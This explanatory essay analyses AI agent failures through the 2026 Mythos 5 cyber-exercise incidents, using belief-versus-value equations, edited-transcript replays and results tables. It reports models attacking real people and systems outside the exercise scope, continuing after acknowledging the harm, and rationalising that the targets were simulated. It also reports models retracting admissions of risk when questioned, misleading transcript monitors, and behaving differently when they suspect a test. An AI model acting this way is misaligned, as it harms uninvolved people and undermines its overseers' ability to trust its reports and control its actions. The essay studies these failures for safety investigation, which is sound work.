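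The standard equations show that beliefs and rewards can also stand in for each other. The value of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}V(s')\,p(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $\beta$ is a discount on the future, $V(s')$ is the value of the next state $s'$, and $p$ now stands for the agent's beliefs about which state comes next. Swap these beliefs for any others, $\tilde p$, and change the reward to

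$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}V(s')\,\bigl[p(s'\mid s,a)-\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)\bigr].$$

The changes to belief and reward cancel, so every $Q$ and every choice stays the same. Behaviour that fits a false belief and decent values therefore also fits a true belief and worse values. Some of these substitute rewards are far-fetched, but one that gives no weight to strangers is plausible.

An investigator who assumes that the agent's beliefs are accurate and solves for its values rules out a false belief from the start. It is usually better to change the evidence and assume that the values stay fixed. She can also change what the agent stands to gain, for instance by letting it give up without a penalty, or try to measure the belief separately by asking the agent about it.

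### The Mythos 5 investigation

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to attack the maintainer of a public software project who had nothing to do with the exercise. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated "personas". AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

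If the model's account is accurate, this was a world-model fault. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation by editing the harness's summary of the model's earlier work from shortly before a key step. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the model was on the live internet and that the maintainer was not among the exercise's authorised targets.

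They then let the model resume its task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator made up the tool results so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked the model, given the same summary, whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was in scope. Each model resumed the task 25 times at each of nine levels of editing, from no clarifications to all 16.

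After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Since there were 25 samples with all 16 edits, the true rate of stopping there could still be as high as about 13%. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section that explicitly prohibited the attack, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 samples (12%, 95% interval about 4% to 30%).

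If the answers reflect the belief at work during the task, Mythos 5 assigned a high probability to harm and acted anyway, which is a policy fault. The effect of the prohibition fits this reading. The 16 edits had already identified the maintainer as real and out of scope, so the new section mainly added an order. Mythos 5 apparently gave more weight to that order than to the harm to a stranger. The edited summary also still contained a list of next steps that continued the attack, so Mythos 5 may have persisted partly because it was following an old plan.

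Five other models also often continued when their own answers indicated that a real person would be harmed: Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5.5 did not attack. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. For the others, a false belief remains a plausible explanation, since a question about harm may itself draw a model's attention to the danger.

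Järviniemi and colleagues also placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it didn't go through with an attack.

| Model | Attempted the final step | Main stated reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
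| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, and it often continued the attack in the replay of the original incident, where much of the preparation was already complete. So its score is not good evidence of a sound policy.

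### Motivated reasoning or an ordinary false belief

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning, meaning that it reached the conclusion that let it continue with its task instead of the one the evidence supported. They don't conclude that it simply knew better.

Part of their evidence is the arguments Mythos 5 gave when they asked it whether the maintainer was real. They listed 15 types of argument that they judged clearly invalid. The most common, which appeared in 90% of responses, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be a planted AI agent. But many human programmers use such assistants. Another, in 34% of responses, was that the exercise must be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it. This is circular because it assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.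 Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

All of the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues treat this one-sidedness as a sign of motive, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the maintainer was real, so good arguments were available only for the correct conclusion. A fairer test would use a case where the false conclusion hinders the task.

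The change over time is harder to explain away. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated as the attack went on. Another model, which read only the tool calls and their results, judged that the new evidence weighed against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, supported a link in one, and did neither in six.

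A habit learned in training could also produce a false belief without any motive. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards assuming that they are in one. A fixed habit doesn't explain why the belief grew stronger as contrary evidence arrived, but a language model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier text could, because every turn of the attack added text that treated the maintainer as a legitimate target. Motivated reasoning could produce the same trend, so the trend alone doesn't show which was the cause.

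### Which belief the action depends on

Anthropic had similar incidents in security exercises built by an outside partner. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a configuration error left it on, and several Claude models attacked real systems as a result. In July 2026, Anthropic said the models appeared to have done this because they mistook the real internet for part of the simulation. In September, after a fuller analysis, it withdrew that explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

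The new analysis covers another run by Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool result from this run in isolation to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5's reasoning clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. Some of this difference is reasonable, because the prompt had told the original model that it was in a simulation, and the copies didn't have that context.

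Anthropic also edited the transcripts and let the models continue. The table shows how often Mythos 5 acted outside the intended environment and how often Opus 4.7, an older model, made any contact with a real company's system.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Rate of action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet is real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line saying that the host is live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
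| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company is years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The Opus 4.7 case shows why an investigator has to vary the right belief. The model mostly assumed that it had permission, and evidence against that assumption usually stopped it. Further evidence that the company was real changed nothing, because the model already recognised this. An investigator who tried only that evidence might have concluded that the model was indifferent to harm. Its belief about permission was false, but it was also reckless, because it questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of the re-runs.

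The result for Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. When there were signs of a real internet, the share of runs in which it mentioned in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. Anthropic concludes that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter it. However, when Anthropic asked it afterwards whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the share of answers acknowledging that they might rose only from 10% to 17%, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The signs may have led Mythos 5 to mention the possibility without making it think harm was much more likely. The unambiguous line stopped it from using the original route, which suggests that it gave real harm some weight, although in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

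Järviniemi and colleagues' 16 clarifications were also fairly unambiguous, yet they didn't stop the same model. Where the information appeared may explain part of the difference. In a further experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 never stopped without the reminder. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its input, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed, and 40% when three turns followed.

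The clarifications were in a summary followed by up to 50 turns of activity, whereas a direct question always comes at the end of the input. Some of the gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions may therefore come from where the information appears, rather than from knowing about the harm and disregarding it. Repeating the clarifications at the end of the input on every turn would help test this. If Mythos 5 then stopped the harmful behavior, the problem would be largely in how it uses older information.

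The clearest case of a belief controlling an action comes from an unreleased research model that broke into an outside system. Anthropic replayed the episode from the point where the model had recognised a real company and inserted a statement into its reasoning, which is about as close as anyone can get to setting $p$ directly. The model backed off in every replay after a statement that the situation was real, in 14% of replays after a neutral statement, and in none after a statement that the situation was simulated.

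Anthropic also changed this model's incentives by telling it that it could end the task without a penalty if a failure in the environment made the task impossible. The model then gave up every time within four turns of the point where its original target had gone offline. It seems to have attacked outsiders both because it had no acceptable way to stop and because it misjudged who they were.

### How far to trust answers, reasoning and tests

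Asking a model what it believes is a poor way to measure $p$. In Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers under normal conditions, but in 27% when told that the answer was a private note. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 2% or less when asked why it was proceeding. It had no new evidence, so at least one of those answers can't have been an accurate report of its belief.

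The reasoning a model writes during a task has similar problems. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm in 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model continued the attack, depending on the model. The lack of such reasoning in the other runs doesn't prove that the model didn't represent harm internally, and a stated reason may not have caused the action.

Anthropic looked for such discrepancies with a tool that translates a network's activations into short descriptions. Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulation at 234 actions, and for 44 of these the tool's description included a statement that something was real. This may indicate a belief that the model did not write down, but Anthropic regards the result as weak evidence because the tool can produce false details. In 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the tool described the model as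 rationalising. This may reveal nothing beyond what the text already shows, since the model was openly arguing for its right to continue.

A misleading account can also affect the judges that read transcripts. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the messages, tool calls and results. Hiding the reasoning isn't always better, though. The monitor caught the research model's attack only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. An investigator should probably read the transcript both with and without the reasoning, starting without it so that the model's explanation doesn't influence her first judgement.

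Another weakness of the replays is that they really are simulations. If a model continues an attack because it has detected the simulation, its belief is true, and its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person. In just 9% of runs replaying the AISI incident, Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated, so detecting the simulation probably doesn't explain its behaviour. It could well explain GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, because in 89% of the broader scenarios that model stated that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident.

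Models that suspect a test of their values may instead behave better than they otherwise would. In the broader scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in its reasoning in 2% of runs, but identified one in 45% of its answers when asked about the scenario's purpose. Newer Anthropic models attacked less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. AISI's caution seems justified, since the newer models were also much more suspicious.

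This is harder to resolve when a model suspects a test but never writes that down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without saying so in its reasoning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, for the newer Mythos 5.2, a judge with access to internal readings linked such suspicion to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An experiment to measure this would have to vary the suspicion while keeping the task the same.

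The main analyses of the two Mythos 5 incidents come from the company that made the model and the institute whose test went wrong. Both have arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to examine the transcripts. METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different document rather than the incident transcripts, and relied on that document alone. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication.

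### When the choice shapes the belief

The three-way division assumes a one-way order. Perception and memory produce a state estimate, and the policy acts on it:

$$s_t=f(x_t,s_{t-1}),\qquad a_t=\pi(s_t).$$

A policy can affect later beliefs without breaking this order, because it chooses what to look at. For example, after reaching the real internet, Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real. Motivated reasoning does break the order, because the agent interprets the same evidence differently depending on what it stands to gain, so the state estimate becomes $s_t=f(x_t,s_{t-1},g)$.

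A third agent gives harm a weight of 100, like the first, but explains away any evidence that would stop it from gaining 2. The table compares it with the other two.

| Agent | Given strong evidence | Belief set directly to 1 | Gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Stops | Stops | Stops; belief stays false |
| Low weight on harm | Continues | Continues | Stops; belief stays true |
| Belief shaped by the gain | Continues | Stops | Stops; belief becomes accurate |

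Strong evidence alone doesn't distinguish the second agent from the third. Setting the belief directly does, but it makes the third agent look like the first, because the false belief is a decisive error in both. Only the last column shows where that belief comes from. If influence runs only from belief to choice, changing what the agent stands to gain while keeping the evidence fixed can't change the belief.

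The research model fits the third row fairly well. It misread the evidence in most replays, stopped when Anthropic wrote the true belief into its reasoning, and gave up when it could do so without penalty. Neither Järviniemi and colleagues nor Anthropic's September analysis reports the last test for Mythos 5. An investigator could give Mythos 5 an easy, authorised way to complete the exercise and then ask it the same questions about the maintainer. If it recognised the maintainer as real more often, that would be much stronger evidence of motivated reasoning than a list of bad arguments.

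Anthropic paused the transcript of its incident at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its harmful plan, at about action 70, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model carried out the plan at about action 1,400. An investigator who examined only the moment of harm would find a false belief and blame the world model, but would more likely blame the policy after going back to the decision, because Mythos 5 had usually acknowledged the risk then when asked.

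The repair also depends on the direction of influence. If a penalty for lateness led a delivery robot to classify closed doors as open, the log would show perception errors, but training the robot on more images of doors might not help for long. The developer would have to change the penalty or train the robot to accept a late delivery.

Anthropic tried something similar with Mythos 5. It took a version from midway through training and trained it further with extra exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher means more biased, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same starting point without the extra exercises, scored about 4.1. So training a model to stop also improved how it read evidence, as one would expect if the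 drive to finish had been distorting its beliefs. But training changes the whole network, so the exercises may also have improved its reading of evidence directly.
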